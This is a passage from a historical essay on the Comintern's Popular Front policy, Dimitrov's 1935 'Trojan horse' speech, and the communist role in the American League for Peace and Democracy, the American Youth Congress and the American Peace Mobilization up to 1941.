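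Thorez has a better claim to have initiated the next step, extending the alliance to the Radicals. On 9 October he proposed to the socialists that they bring in the middle classes. On the morning of 24 October a Comintern delegation that included Gottwald and Togliatti tried to talk him out of a speech he was to give that evening in Nantes, where the Radicals were about to hold their congress. He gave it anyway, and McDermott and Agnew date the term "Popular Front" from that speech. But Fried probably supported him, and in August Comintern leaders had themselves discussed approaching peasant and lower-middle-class parties.

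Marxistarkiv's *Dimitrovs dagbok*, a Swedish edition of Dimitrov's diary, says historians now agree that Thorez staged the turn, and cites an article by McDermott. McDermott and Agnew's account supports this for the October step but not for the May one. Höbel argues more broadly in *Il Comintern e l'Europa occidentale (1919-1935)* that the European parties helped shape the general line, which fits both steps.

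Stalin apparently approved the policy only in December 1934. The ECCI's presidium then endorsed the French party's conduct after a bitter debate, and the Comintern ratified the slogan in January 1935.

Kendall treats the Popular Front as a by-product of Soviet diplomacy. France proposed a mutual defence treaty to Moscow in October 1933, the Soviet Union joined the League of Nations in September 1934, and the two countries signed their pact on 2 May 1935. In his view, the Popular Front was designed to win mass support for this policy. But the ECCI was still denouncing socialists as fascists in December 1933, when Soviet leaders were already turning towards the Western powers. McDermott and Agnew also quote the historian Julian Jackson's observation that French supporters of a firm policy against Germany tended to be on the centre-right, which makes helping the left against them an unlikely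 way to obtain a treaty.

Diplomacy better explains why Stalin accepted the policy than how it began. By late 1934 the policy suited Soviet diplomacy well, because the Radicals favoured an understanding with Moscow. Dimitrov and Thorez could experiment only as long as Stalin let them.

On national defence, the French communists plainly put Soviet interests first. In 1932 they had called voting for a war budget "a dishonour and a crime". On 15 May 1935 Stalin and the French foreign minister, Pierre Laval, issued a statement in which Stalin fully approved of French rearmament. Within a day the party was putting up posters that read "Stalin is Right!" Laval had limited faith in the alliance. Haslam notes that in October 1934 he had told a Soviet diplomat that he saw a pact as a way to reach an accommodation with Germany.

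### Dimitrov's argument at the Seventh Congress

The Comintern's Seventh Congress opened in Moscow on 25 July 1935 with 513 delegates from 65 parties. Dimitrov gave the main report, *The Fascist Offensive and the Tasks of the Communist International* (1935), on 2 August. He defined fascism in power as the open terrorist dictatorship of the most reactionary, chauvinistic and imperialist elements of finance capital. This definition limited the enemy to a small group, so almost anyone else could be an ally.

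Dimitrov also insisted that fascism replaced one form of state with another, that it was a serious mistake to ignore the difference, and that communists should defend every democratic liberty they still had. In 1931 the ECCI had told communists that it was a mistake to contrast fascism with parliamentary democracy.

Dimitrov argued that fascism had won because the working class was divided, and he put most of the blame on the social democrats. He admitted that communists had underestimated the danger and had failed to take German anger over the Versailles treaty seriously. He said that fascists attracted people by appealing to their urgent needs and even to their sense of justice, so communists had to take the masses "as they are, and not as we should like to have them".

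The core of the Popular Front was to be an alliance of communist and socialist workers. Dimitrov wanted peasants, artisans, small traders and intellectuals to gather around this alliance, and he was willing to approach their parties even when he disliked the leaders. He observed that where agents of big capital led such parties, most members often did not know their leaders' real politics. The Labour Party had said much the same about communist fronts two years earlier.

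Dimitrov answered socialists who suspected a manoeuvre by inviting them to take part honestly and expose it. He promised not to attack anyone who supported joint action, and said communists were not now proposing an alliance to establish a proletarian dictatorship, though he did not pretend to have given up that aim. He told the delegates that joint action was a way to convince social democratic workers that communist policy was correct.

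He was just as frank that an anti-fascist coalition government could not bring "final salvation". Communists might support or even join one in a political crisis, but they had to go on preparing for revolution. He criticized the communist ministers in Saxony in 1923 for failing to arm the workers and behaving like ordinary parliamentarians. For a full merger, the socialists would have to accept a Soviet form of dictatorship and a party organized on Bolshevik lines.

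In his reply to the debate on 13 August, Dimitrov (1935) agreed that some communists had called everyone outside their own camp fascist, and that this had weakened them. He rejected the view that Roosevelt's New Deal was a step towards fascism. He made fun of comrades who wanted a fixed sequence that began with a local front, then a regional one, then trade union unity. He said there could be no Popular Front in Britain until Labour's supporters agreed to work with communists, whereas in Poland an alliance with the peasants might come first.

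### The "Trojan horse" passage

In a passage of the August report that became notorious, Dimitrov recalled how the Greeks had taken Troy with a wooden horse after failing to storm its walls, and said revolutionary workers "should not be shy about using the same tactics". Opponents took this as an admission that the Popular Front was a plan to enter democratic organizations and capture them.

The passage comes at the end of a section on countries where fascists were already in power. Communists there, Dimitrov said, had to work inside the mass organizations that the regime had forced on the workers. He named the following:

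- the Labour Front, the Nazi body that had replaced the German trade unions, and the fascist unions in Italy
- the Hitler Youth
- *Kraft durch Freude* and *Dopolavoro*, the German and Italian leisure organizations
- sports organizations and cooperatives

Communists were to win elected posts in these bodies, for example as shop stewards, and take up everyday complaints until the members came into conflict with the regime. This was infiltration, and it had to be secret, because an open communist in the Labour Front would have gone to a concentration camp. But a dictatorship ran these organizations, and their members often belonged against their will.

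American officials received the passage without most of this context. Bullitt (1935), in *The Ambassador in the Soviet Union (Bullitt) to the Secretary of State*, telegraphed excerpts that *Pravda* had printed on 6 August. They begin with Dimitrov's remarks on the United States, where he wanted communists to help create a farmers' and workers' party. His greetings to political prisoners follow after an omission, and then the Trojan horse passage. The excerpts leave out the section on the Labour Front and the other fascist bodies. They also put the greetings out of order, since Dimitrov gave them well before he discussed America.

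The telegram keeps the words "our Fascist enemy", so a careful reader in Washington could still tell whom Dimitrov meant, but a hasty one could easily have connected the horse with the American party described above it.

The American communist party held its convention in May 1938 under the slogan "Communism Is Twentieth Century Americanism". In *Three Years' Application of the Program of the Seventh World Congress*, the party's leader, Earl Browder (1938), complained that newspapers had almost unanimously reported that Dimitrov had recommended Trojan horse tactics. The newspapers concluded, he wrote, that the party wanted to get inside American democracy to destroy it. Browder called this a forgery and printed Dimitrov's passage in full.

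He was right about what it meant, but "forgery" is probably too strong, because on his own description the newspapers' main offence was to leave out whom the tactics were for. He was not a scrupulous editor himself, since he introduced the passage by joining sentences that are many paragraphs apart in Dimitrov's report without marking the gap.

The newspapers could have found better evidence elsewhere. Dimitrov said the proposed American party would be "neither Socialist nor Communist", but he wanted communists to lead the movement to create it and to keep the initiative away from anti-communists. He also hoped that elected non-party committees in factories and neighbourhoods would train large numbers of "non-Party Bolsheviks". These proposals applied to democracies, and they were close to the ECCI's 1926 description of a broad movement bound to a more or less invisible fraction.

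### The French coalition in office

On 14 July 1935, as delegates gathered for the congress, communists, socialists and Radicals marched together in Paris. Dimitrov put the crowd at half a million. The parties agreed on a common programme in January 1936, and the communist and socialist trade unions reunited in March.

In the elections that spring, each constituency elected one deputy, so the parties did not need a joint list. A candidate needed an absolute majority to win in the first round but only a plurality in the second, a week later. The coalition parties ran against each other in the first round and then generally withdrew in favour of whichever of them had done best.

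Suppose a conservative won 42% in the first round, a communist 22%, a socialist 20% and a Radical 16%. If all four stood again and nobody changed their vote, the conservative would win. If the socialist and the Radical withdrew, their 36% would decide the result. The communist would need more than 20 of those 36 points if the rest of their voters abstained, and more than 28 if the rest switched to the conservative. The bargain between the party leaders therefore depended on enough socialist and Radical voters being willing to vote for a communist.

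Evidently many did. In 1932, when the communists generally refused to withdraw for socialists, they won 8.4% of the vote but only about 2% of the seats. In 1936 their share of the vote did not quite double, while their seats increased sixfold. McDermott and Agnew give these figures for the party and the trade unions:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the vote | 8.4% (1932) | 15.3% (1936) |
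| Seats in the Chamber | 12 (1932) | 72 (1936) |
| Party members | 87,000 (1935) | 326,500 (1937) |
| Trade union members | 786,000 (1935) | 3,960,000 (1937) |

The socialist leader Léon Blum became prime minister and invited the communists into his government. Their leaders were apparently divided, but the ECCI's secretariat had repeatedly warned them against joining, and they refused. They promised to support Blum in parliament and act outside it as a "ministry of the masses". Staying out of the government followed Dimitrov's advice that communists should take office only in a revolutionary crisis. It also allowed them to share the credit for popular measures without being held responsible for unpopular ones.

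Before Blum took office, a wave of strikes and factory occupations had begun. In June employers agreed to raise wages and recognize collective bargaining, and parliament soon voted for paid holidays and a forty-hour week. More than 100,000 people joined the Communist Party between May and July. Its leaders nevertheless tried to calm the strikers, and Thorez told them one must know how to end a strike. Moscow wanted a strong France as an ally, and the occupations were frightening the Radicals, whose support the coalition needed.

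McDermott and Agnew see this as the basic contradiction of the policy. The communists wanted to push France towards the Soviet Union and also to build a mass movement, but the stronger the movement grew, the more it alarmed the moderate politicians who had to approve the alliance. Soviet diplomats were also uneasy about the French party's success.

The partners soon quarrelled over Spain, where General Franco and other officers rebelled in July 1936. Blum first agreed to send the Spanish Republic arms but then joined Britain in a policy of non-intervention. The communists protested and in December abstained in a vote of confidence on his foreign policy. Blum resigned in June 1937 after the Senate refused him emergency financial powers.

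News of the Moscow trials and Stalin's purges made socialists and liberals less willing to work with communists anywhere. Of 68 German communist leaders who had fled from Hitler to the Soviet Union, 41 died in the purges. Daladier returned as prime minister in April 1938. That September he signed the Munich agreement, which gave Hitler part of Czechoslovakia, and the communists voted against it. The Radicals left the coalition that autumn, and a general strike against Daladier's labour decrees failed on 30 November.

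### What the partners knew

Shortly before the pact of July 1934, Blum wrote that he was convinced the communists' change of policy came from Moscow. He signed because he thought the alliance useful anyway, and he could watch what his partners did with it. The Radicals could demand a moderate programme in return for their support, and they left when the alliance no longer suited them. A member of the Japanese women's league in the famine campaign could do neither, because she did not know that communists controlled the league.

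Two other socialist parties refused because of the same knowledge, without needing to discover a hidden fraction first. In March 1934 the British Labour Party told the communists that it would be idle to ignore their fundamental differences. The Czechoslovak social democrats replied in July that they could not take an offer of unity seriously after years of communist attacks.

The alliance was not completely open. Blum did not see the ECCI's messages to the French party about his government. A front organization, the anti-war movement that had grown out of the Amsterdam and Salle Pleyel congresses, also sat on the coalition's national committee, so the communists had more influence there than the party's own seat gave them. But the Radicals and socialists had their own leaders, newspapers and voters, and they could bring down the government. The Social Democrats on the German exiles' committee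 at the Lutetia also had their own leaders, newspapers and voters. They had no government to bring down, but they could leave the committee.

### Spain

In Spain the Popular Front included republicans, socialists, the small Communist Party and the POUM, a party of anti-Stalinist Marxists. The coalition narrowly won the election of February 1936. Once the civil war began, the Soviet Union became the Republic's main supplier of arms. This made breaking with the communists more dangerous for Spanish ministers, who risked losing the war, than for French Radicals, who risked losing an election.

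The communists joined the Spanish government in September 1936, but Stalin still wanted Spain to look like a parliamentary democracy. In December he advised the socialist prime minister, Francisco Largo Caballero, to conciliate the middle classes and keep republicans in the government, so that Spain's enemies could not call it a communist republic. Dimitrov had said much the same to Comintern leaders in July, two months before Stalin decided to send arms.

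McDermott and Agnew think this policy also made military sense, because the Republic needed a united army and the support of moderates. They do not extend that defence to the campaign against the POUM, which had been a partner in the electoral pact. In December 1936 the ECCI demanded the POUM's complete destruction. The following May, fighting broke out in Barcelona between government and communist forces on one side and anarchists and the POUM on the other. The POUM knew who its enemies were, but this did not protect it. The government then banned the party, and Soviet agents murdered its leader, Andreu Nin.

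Spain's socialist and communist youth organizations merged in the spring of 1936. Dimitrov had told young communists at the congress to work for joint associations with young socialists. The socialists were the larger group in Spain, but their leader, Santiago Carrillo, visited Moscow before the merger and joined the Communist Party that November, as did other leaders of the new organization. The Socialist Party thus lost most of its youth movement to a much smaller rival.

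The merger and Carrillo's change of party were both public. Even so, someone who had joined the Young Socialists in 1935 could be in a communist-led organization two years later without having decided to change sides. Of the open alliances of these years, this one came closest to the experience of belonging to a front.

### Anti-fascism and Soviet interests

The case for the policy's sincerity is strongest among the movement's ordinary members. French communists joined committees with socialists in February 1934 against their leaders' wishes and with nothing to gain in Moscow. Communists also had good reason to fear fascism, which had killed or imprisoned thousands of them. The historian Geoff Eley, quoted at length in McIlroy and Campbell's *The most fruitful period in the history of the British left*, argues that the new alliances had to be principled because deceiving one's partners was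 self-defeating. He sees the Popular Front as a real change in socialist thinking, in which communists presented socialism as the continuation of older democratic traditions.

McIlroy and Campbell reply that Eley takes too much communist rhetoric at face value and underestimates how closely the policy followed Soviet needs. Critics further to the left objected to the alliance itself. The British Trotskyist Duncan Hallas calls it class collaboration, and argues that the middle-class supporters it attracted were helping Stalin to bury a revolutionary tradition they feared. None of these critics denies that communist policy had changed, but they object that the change served the Soviet Union. Kendall writes that the Comintern set aside the decisions of six congresses against supporting capitalist governments, and McIlroy and Campbell call the Popular Front an important shift.

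Revolution officially remained the aim after the change, and Dimitrov told the delegates plainly that only a revolution on the Soviet model would do. His report is less useful as evidence of motive. A communist could want to stop Hitler, protect the Soviet Union and prepare for revolution at once, and in 1935 there was little need to choose between them.

McIlroy and Campbell studied the 47 people who served on the British party's Central Committee between 1935 and 1939, and found that none expressed discomfort with the turn to the Popular Front in 1935. They take this as a sign of obedience to Moscow. It may well be, but many communists had wanted such a policy since Hitler came to power, and people rarely protest orders they like. The Nazi-Soviet pact of August 1939 was a harder test of obedience, because it required them to give up an alliance they believed in.

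## American peace and youth organizations and the reversals of 1939 and 1941

When Stalin made his pact with Hitler, American communists were working in two organizations made up mostly of non-communists. The American League for Peace and Democracy campaigned against fascism and had almost 20,000 dues-paying members. The American Youth Congress was a federation of student, church, union and other youth groups, and its most important supporter was Eleanor Roosevelt, the president's wife. The communists changed their position on the war in 1939 and again in 1941, and each time their allies had to decide whether to follow.

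### From Amsterdam to New York

The League grew out of a congress against war that Münzenberg organized in Amsterdam in August 1932, although the writers Henri Barbusse and Romain Rolland officially convened it. The congress was about "imperialist" war, and Braskén points out that it had nothing to do with anti-fascism.

*Investigation of Un-American Propaganda Activities in the United States* (1940), by the House Special Committee on Un-American Activities, counts 830 avowed communists among the 2,196 delegates, or 38%. The committee, usually called the Dies Committee after its chairman, the Texas Democrat Martin Dies, was hostile to communists and had no reason to understate their numbers. Another 291 delegates called themselves social democrats but, in the committee's view, agreed with the communists completely. The two groups formed a majority, of 51%, only when combined. The congress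 nevertheless voted unanimously for a programme that promised not to let the Soviet Union "be touched".

An American committee of sixty people continued the work, with communists as its secretaries. In August 1933 the Amsterdam movement merged with the anti-fascist movement that had met at the Salle Pleyel in Paris. A few weeks later 2,616 delegates from 35 states met in New York, with Barbusse presiding, and founded the American League Against War and Fascism. Copsey (2011), in *Communists and the Inter-War Anti-Fascist Struggle in the United States and Britain*, cites an estimate that communists controlled 35 of the 51 organizations that sponsored the meeting. In December Earl Browder, the leader of the American party, told the Comintern that the party had led it "quite openly".

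The estimate came from J. B. Matthews, a Socialist who became the League's first chairman and later wrote *Odyssey of a Fellow Traveler*. Browder was vice-chairman, and Donald Henderson, another communist, ran the national office. Matthews told the Dies Committee that Browder had chosen him to attract the Socialist Party, and that the communists then meant to drive out its leaders and keep its ordinary members. He had turned against his old allies and soon went to work for the committee, so he had a motive to make the plan sound sinister. But his account matches the Comintern's 1933 policy of seeking unity with socialist workers while bypassing their leaders.

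If that was the plan, the communists ruined it themselves. On 16 February 1934 the Socialists held a meeting at Madison Square Garden in support of the Austrian workers who had just fought Dollfuss. About 18,000 people came, including 1,000 to 2,000 communists who broke up the meeting. People threw chairs from the balconies, and the noise drowned out the speakers. Matthews and six other Socialists on the League's executive resigned. The League replied that it had taken no part in the fight and called the resignations "pure and simple desertions".

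Matthews returned the next year as a member of the League's National Bureau and stayed until September 1936. He evidently knew a good deal about the communists' role and tolerated it, so he is an informative witness but a poor example of a deceived member.

### Who ran the League and who paid

By March 1934 the League had a new chairman, Harry Ward, a Methodist who taught at Union Theological Seminary in New York and chaired the American Civil Liberties Union. His background reassured liberals and pacifists.

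Benjamin Gitlow, a former secretary of the Communist Party, told the Dies Committee how the party had set up such bodies in his day. It first gathered a few reliable sympathizers, who issued a call, adopted a programme that the party had written, and then looked for sponsors. The secretary was always a communist, because the secretary handled the letters and files. They wanted a prominent person as president and, if that person was unlikely to go along with the communists, preferred someone too busy to pay attention. A small executive did the actual work.

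Gitlow had left the party before the League existed, and his recipe only partly fits it. Henderson was the communist secretary, but Ward actively led the League for almost six years and defended its policies in public.

The League insisted that no party had a majority on any of its committees or ever would. This was true, but in 1934 communists held just under half the seats on the national executive, so they needed very few other votes for a majority. Their share fell to about a quarter by 1936. Those figures leave out non-communists who represented communist-controlled affiliates, such as the International Workers Order, an insurance society.

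Yet most party members ignored the League. According to an internal party document from 1934, some districts regarded it as an extra burden and assigned it people they could not use elsewhere. In 1936 only 4.3% of American communists, around 1,750 people, had joined, despite appeals from their leaders. The League forbade affiliated organizations to sell their literature or sing party songs at its meetings, and in July 1935 it had to remind local communists of the rule. The party still recruited about 200 people through the League in New York City between October 1934 and May 1935.

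Browder claimed in 1936 that the League had more than three million members, but he was counting everyone who belonged to an affiliated organization. Fewer than 10,000 individuals paid dues at the end of that year, though the number rose to 19,857 by the end of 1938. Nearly half the members in 1937 seem to have lived in New York. Most members came from the professions and the middle class, and trade unions sent less than 14% of the delegates to the League's 1936 congress.

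The party gave the League between $2,000 and $3,000 a year, as Ward and the party's financial secretary testified under oath. The Dies Committee put this at about 15% of the League's budget, which implies total spending of roughly $13,000 to $20,000. No other national organization contributed a significant amount. Lecture tours by Barbusse, Lord Marley and the British writer John Strachey also raised money, and the League's magazine, *Fight*, had a circulation of almost 30,000 in 1934. The League depended far less on communist money than the Brussels congress of 1927 had, so the party's influence must have come mainly from the people it placed in the office and on the executive.

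The Communist Party's influence on the American League Against War and Fascism was fairly open. The League's vice-chairman was the best-known communist in the country, and the party's own newspaper, the *Daily Worker*, printed the *Manifesto and Program of the American League Against War and Fascism* (1934). The NYU Libraries describe the League's magazine, *Fight*, as a Communist Party initiative, but the League's membership as very broad, including other left-wing groups, trade unions and African American civic organizations. Members could easily learn about the party's part in founding the League, but it was much harder to see how decisions reached the national office.

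### A new name and a new policy in 1937

The League's first three programmes began with the same demand, to stop the manufacture and transport of munitions. This suited pacifists, and it suited communists as long as they expected the capitalist countries to attack the Soviet Union. By the late 1930s the League was campaigning for collective security, under which the democracies would act with the Soviet Union against aggressors. That policy might eventually require the munitions the League had wanted to stop.

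In 1937 the League changed its name to the American League for Peace and Democracy, saying this would allow wider representation and help it recruit individual members. The Communist Party formally left the League, but party members stayed and the party continued to fund it. The change fitted the party's new strategy of presenting fascism as an attack on American democracy and appealing to people well beyond the labour movement.

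Ward denied that Moscow had dictated any of this. "I should say that the Comintern was following us and the French movement," he said. He may have been partly right, since Copsey notes that Browder apparently initiated the party's new strategy and the Comintern endorsed it later. The Italian invasion of Ethiopia and the war in Spain had also given many people with no loyalty to Moscow a reason to lose faith in an arms embargo, so members who changed their minds between 1934 and 1938 could honestly feel that events had persuaded them.

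The new policy made the League more respectable. The League established contacts with members of Congress and of Roosevelt's cabinet, and the chairman of its Washington branch testified that 700 government employees belonged to it. The party had also come to admire the president. In 1933 its newspaper had drawn the blue eagle, the symbol of his National Recovery Administration, with a swastika in its claws, but by late 1937 the party regarded him as the leading anti-fascist spokesman in the capitalist democracies.

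### How Viola Ilma lost her congress

Communists and their allies had helped to build the League, but Viola Ilma, a young New Yorker, founded the American Youth Congress to bring the country's youth organizations together to discuss unemployment and other problems. She got Anne Morgan, the daughter of the banker J. P. Morgan, to support the project, and the congress met at New York University in the summer of 1934.

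According to Concerning History's *Modern Youth, Remarkable Woman*, members of the Young Communist League came to the congress without Ilma's knowledge, as delegates of other organizations or as unaffiliated young people. They claimed to speak for a majority and demanded a vote on the officers and the rules, which Ilma had settled beforehand. They then invited speakers of their own, including Browder, and denounced Ilma as a fascist who wanted to organize American youth as Hitler had organized German youth. The congress split in two. Ilma's half soon disappeared, and her opponents kept the name.

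The communists had not done this alone. In *The American Youth Congress*, written for a Socialist paper, Thurber (1936) said that left-wing groups, including the Young Socialists, had "captured" the meeting. He too called Ilma a fascist and said she had taken the idea from her study of Hitler's youth organization. An encyclopedia article, *American Youth Congress*, describes her as a political moderate. The accusation of fascism is weak evidence that she was a fascist, because communists in 1934 also applied the word to Roosevelt's policies and to the Socialist leaders.

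Unusually, the communists described in print how they had prevailed at the Youth Congress. Gil Green, who led the Young Communist League, spoke at the Comintern's Seventh Congress in 1935, and a New York publisher issued his speech as a pamphlet that October. In *Young Communists and Unity of the Youth*, Green (1935) said that his comrades had learned of a "fascist" youth congress with government backing and decided to "meet the enemy face to face", although some of them thought they were too weak. He said that, together with other anti-fascists, they "turned the Youth Congress into a broad united front".

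Green said that some young communists then felt uneasy in such mixed company and wanted to narrow the movement, but the party's Central Committee told them to keep it as broad as possible. The young communists stopped trying to impose their own slogans. Religious delegates to the second congress feared that the communists wanted to spread atheism, so the communists agreed to let them hold church services on Sunday morning. Green took care to have as many groups as possible help write the Declaration of Rights of American Youth, which the congress adopted. By his count, the movement represented more than a million young people, and 150 trade unions took part in the second congress.

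Green also told the Comintern that in less than a year his organization had built 175 units inside the large youth organizations. Members were to turn these organizations from "centers of bourgeois influence" into centres of joint struggle under working-class influence, without weakening them. He complained that some communists exaggerated facts, took all the credit and pushed other young people aside, which made it easier for opponents to say that communists wanted to dominate. Most of his advice concerned good manners, and much of it would have improved any coalition, but a member of a church youth club had no obvious way of knowing that the club contained a communist unit.

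The Youth Congress had no individual members, only affiliated organizations, most of which had nothing to do with communism. A small group of officers spoke for all of them between meetings. The NYU Libraries note that its director, Joseph Cadden, and its secretary, Joseph Lash, also belonged to communist front organizations, though this does not prove that either belonged to the party. The Dies Committee left the Youth Congress off its list of eleven fronts, but thought that the communist minority had sometimes had an influence "out of all proportion to its size".

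### What the youth leaders told Eleanor Roosevelt

At first the Youth Congress attacked the New Deal for doing too little for young people. By the end of the decade, Lash described it as "a student brain of the New Deal". The VCU Social Welfare History Project's *American Youth Congress* gives Eleanor Roosevelt much of the credit for the change. She befriended the officers, raised money for them and went to some of their meetings. The officers connected her with young people and gained access to the White House through her.

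Eleanor Roosevelt knew about the accusations against the Youth Congress. In her early 1939 article *Keepers of Democracy* (Eleanor Roosevelt Papers Project), she mentioned someone who had told her in all seriousness that it was a communist organization, and used the conversation as an example of the fear and intolerance she saw spreading through the country. That July the Youth Congress met in New York, where its delegates claimed to represent 4.7 million young people, and she praised the creed they adopted.

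Eleanor Roosevelt recalled in her memoirs that she had invited some of the leaders to her sitting room and asked each where they stood politically. They all said they had no connection with the Communist Party, and she decided to take their word for it.

In November 1939, three months after the Nazi-Soviet pact, the Dies Committee summoned Joseph Lash and other youth leaders. Eleanor Roosevelt met them the night before to give them advice, attended the hearing and fed them at the White House. The Eleanor Roosevelt Papers Project's *ER and the Dies Committee* adds that she offered to testify because she believed the committee had wrongly accused them. Her presence gave them more protection than an ordinary sponsor could have.

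During the war she told a student conference that there had been "a custom of using people" to serve young communist groups. Time reported her as saying that the people doing this "did not honestly declare themselves". The published passage does not name the leaders she meant, but it marks a clear change from 1939, when she had treated the same suspicion as a symptom of intolerance. She had been willing to work with radicals who criticized her husband, but she objected to their hiding who they were.

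### The pact of August 1939

Germany and the Soviet Union signed a non-aggression pact on 23 August 1939. Within weeks, the American Communist Party had stopped calling for an alliance against Hitler and begun to denounce Britain and France. The table shows how the organizations changed over the next two years.

| Organization | Before the pact | From the pact to 21 June 1941 | After 22 June 1941 |
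|---|---|---|---|
| Communist Party | Collective security and a boycott of German goods | Campaigned against Britain and France; dropped the boycott by December 1939 | Supported the war against Germany |
| American League | From the late 1930s, joint action against aggressors | Washington branch defended the pact; the League disbanded in February 1940 | No longer existed |
| American Youth Congress | Ally of the New Deal | In February 1940, marched against aid to Finland and "imperialist war" | Effectively disbanded by the end of 1941 |
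| American Peace Mobilization | Did not exist | From September 1940, opposed American intervention | Changed its name and supported the war |

The League held its annual parade in August, just after the news of the pact. Few people came, and speakers tried to defend the pact. The executive of the Washington branch stated that it was "not an agreement for the partition of Poland" and called it the only real contribution anyone had made to Polish security. Germany attacked Poland on 1 September, Soviet troops invaded from the east on 17 September, and the two governments divided the country.

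Mrs Clinton Barr, a member of the League's national committee, told the Dies Committee that the League had asked her to give a radio talk after the pact. She said the secretary of the Communist Party in Wisconsin completely rewrote her text, removing unflattering references to Hitler among other things. She refused to read the new version and resigned. The Dies Committee had every reason to publicize her story, but the story is also the most specific evidence in its report on the League, because it shows a party official overruling one of the League's own leaders to apply the new policy.

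Many others left, perhaps as many as 1,000 a month by Copsey's estimate. At that rate, the League would have lost about 5,000 members, a quarter of its 1938 total, in the five months before it disbanded in February 1940. Copsey also reports that late in 1939 the League had about as many communists as in 1936, and that they made up about 10% of its membership. If there were still about 1,750 of them, the League had some 17,500 members left, which also suggests a decline from 1938.

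Both calculations are rough, but they suggest that most members had not formally resigned by the time the League closed. Some may have agreed with its leaders about the war. Others had probably just stopped attending without resigning. The League had spent years telling people that the Soviet Union was Hitler's firmest opponent, so it could not easily give them a reason to stay after the Nazi-Soviet pact.

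### In the rain at the White House

The Youth Congress outlasted the League and survived for about two years after the pact. On 30 November 1939 the Soviet Union invaded Finland, which made it harder for communists to argue that Moscow simply wanted peace. In February 1940 the Youth Congress brought thousands of young people to Washington for a "citizenship institute".

The Trotskyist Ernest Erber reported on the event for his party's newspaper in *The American Youth Congress* (Erber, 1940). He counted about 4,600 registered delegates but thought that only about a thousand represented genuine organizations. The rest came from bodies close to the communists or from groups such as the "Streamlined Dance Group", whose existence he plainly doubted. He wrote that the leaders allowed no resolutions or speakers from the floor, and that anyone who wanted to speak had to hand in a slip with their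 name and organization. He detested the organizers and could expect no hearing from them, so his estimate of who was a communist is unreliable. His description of the procedure is more useful, because those rules would have prevented any delegate from challenging the platform.

On Saturday 10 February the delegates marched to the White House in the rain with banners reading "The Yanks Ain't Coming" and "Not a Dime for Mannerheim", the Finnish commander. President Roosevelt welcomed them and said that under a different form of government they could not have met on the White House lawn (Roosevelt, 1940, *Address to the Delegates of the American Youth Congress*). He then called the Soviet Union a dictatorship like any other and defended help for Finland, and some of the crowd booed.

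A few hours later the delegates gave several ovations to John L. Lewis, the non-communist head of the Congress of Industrial Organizations, who bitterly mocked the president's speech. They also listened to Aubrey Williams, the head of the government's youth programme, ask for billions of dollars to put young people to work. When he defended giving army recruiters a list of the young people in his programme, they booed him until he could not go on. Erber noted that only six months earlier the young communists' magazine had printed articles on the advantages of army life.

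Eleanor Roosevelt had found beds for hundreds of the delegates, including, by Erber's account, more than a hundred at the White House. On Sunday evening she sat on the platform while speakers repeatedly called her husband a warmonger, and then answered questions. She told the Youth Congress that it need not "adopt resolutions on anything it does not believe". The Harvard Crimson's *Child, Husband and Wife*, a student editorial, objected that her statement upheld the right of a minority to speak for everyone it claimed to represent.

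By then Catholic and Republican youth organizations were boycotting the Youth Congress, and a rival body claimed almost two million members. The *Crimson* reported that other groups were preparing to secede, though no complete list of the affiliates that left seems to exist. That summer 482 delegates from 299 local and national groups still came to the annual convention in Wisconsin. Time's *Youth* reported that the Youth Congress still refused to condemn communism by name or expel communists, on the grounds that everyone deserved a hearing. Non-communists could defend this respectable principle, but it also protected the people who had caused the quarrel.

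Eleanor Roosevelt withdrew gradually from the American Youth Congress. Late in 1940, Time still called her the Youth Congress's "friend & guardian" when she helped launch a new programme for the International Student Service, an older organization that aided refugee students. The Youth Congress had lost most of its influence by 1941 and had effectively disbanded by the end of that year.

### The American Peace Mobilization

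After the League closed, communists tried to revive it as local peace associations. The Socialists mocked this as an attempt to rebuild the "American League for War and Hypocrisy". Over Labor Day weekend in 1940, about 6,000 delegates met in Chicago and founded what became the American Peace Mobilization. Its aims included staying out of the war, protecting the right to strike, repealing laws against foreigners and winning full civil rights for black Americans, according to the TriCollege Libraries' *American People's Mobilization Collected Records*. A person could support all of these aims without caring what happened to the Soviet Union. Millions of Americans, many of them conservatives, also opposed entering the war.

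From 9 May 1941 the Mobilization picketed the White House day and night. Time's *National Affairs* described signs that opposed naval convoys for Britain and quoted Roosevelt's promises to keep out of foreign wars. The picketing stopped on Saturday 21 June, after 1,029 hours and a reported total of 1,784 participants, and Germany invaded the Soviet Union that night.

The Washington Post's *White House Pickets Stop at 1,029 Hours* (1941) reported that the organizers had arranged the end of the picket in advance, which suggests that the invasion did not send the picketers home. Frederick Field, the Mobilization's executive secretary, climbed onto the base of the White House fence, declared the picket a success and told more than 200 people, "we cannot weaken our efforts". He seems not to have known that the policy was about to change.

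The organization's reversal in June 1941 is much stronger evidence of control. Members were still picketing on Friday 20 June to keep America out of the war. On Sunday 22 June, the day Germany invaded the Soviet Union, the organization renamed itself the American People's Mobilization, according to the Penn Libraries, and it went on to support the war against Germany. It could hardly have consulted its local peace clubs in a single day.

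### Why members stayed or left

One reading is that the members were instruments of Soviet foreign policy. This fits the officials well. The party secretary in Wisconsin removed criticism of Hitler from a speech, and the Mobilization changed its position within a day of the German attack. Soviet interests explain the timing of both decisions better than any event in the United States does. Members added weight to these decisions whether or not they agreed, because officers could claim to speak for thousands or even millions of people.

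The other reading is that most members had their own reasons and stayed only as long as the organization served them. Even the Dies Committee accepted the first point, finding that the great majority of the League's members were people who "simply believe in peace and democracy". The Youth Congress had also taken up unemployment, which its members cared about without anyone's direction.

Two imaginary members show how these motives could lead people to different choices. Both joined the League in 1933, one because she opposed every war and the other because he wanted to stop Hitler. She would have liked the demand to stop munitions, disliked collective security, felt at home in the Peace Mobilization in 1940 and had to leave it in June 1941. He would have been happiest in 1938 and left after the pact. Neither could have agreed with the communists throughout without changing their mind when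 the party line changed. Some people surely did, since the fall of France and the invasion of Russia changed many minds outside the party too.

The resignations of 1939 suggest that thousands of members were following their own convictions, though they don't show this for everyone who remained. There are no comparable figures for pacifists who left the Peace Mobilization in 1941. The two readings also apply to different people, since a small group could follow Soviet policy while most members followed their own convictions. For several years before the pact, the two groups wanted much the same thing.

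The Dies Committee found it "difficult to understand" why the League's majority had not asserted itself more. One reason is that leaving was much easier. Matthews resigned in 1934, Mrs Barr resigned in 1939, and the groups that objected to the Youth Congress boycotted it or set up a rival. To take back the national office, the majority would have had to organize as well as the communists had, but its members were scattered across the country and many belonged only through a union or a club. Each resignation also removed someone who might have voted against the new policy and left the communists with a larger share of the remaining membership.

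## Fellow travellers and Soviet hospitality to foreign intellectuals

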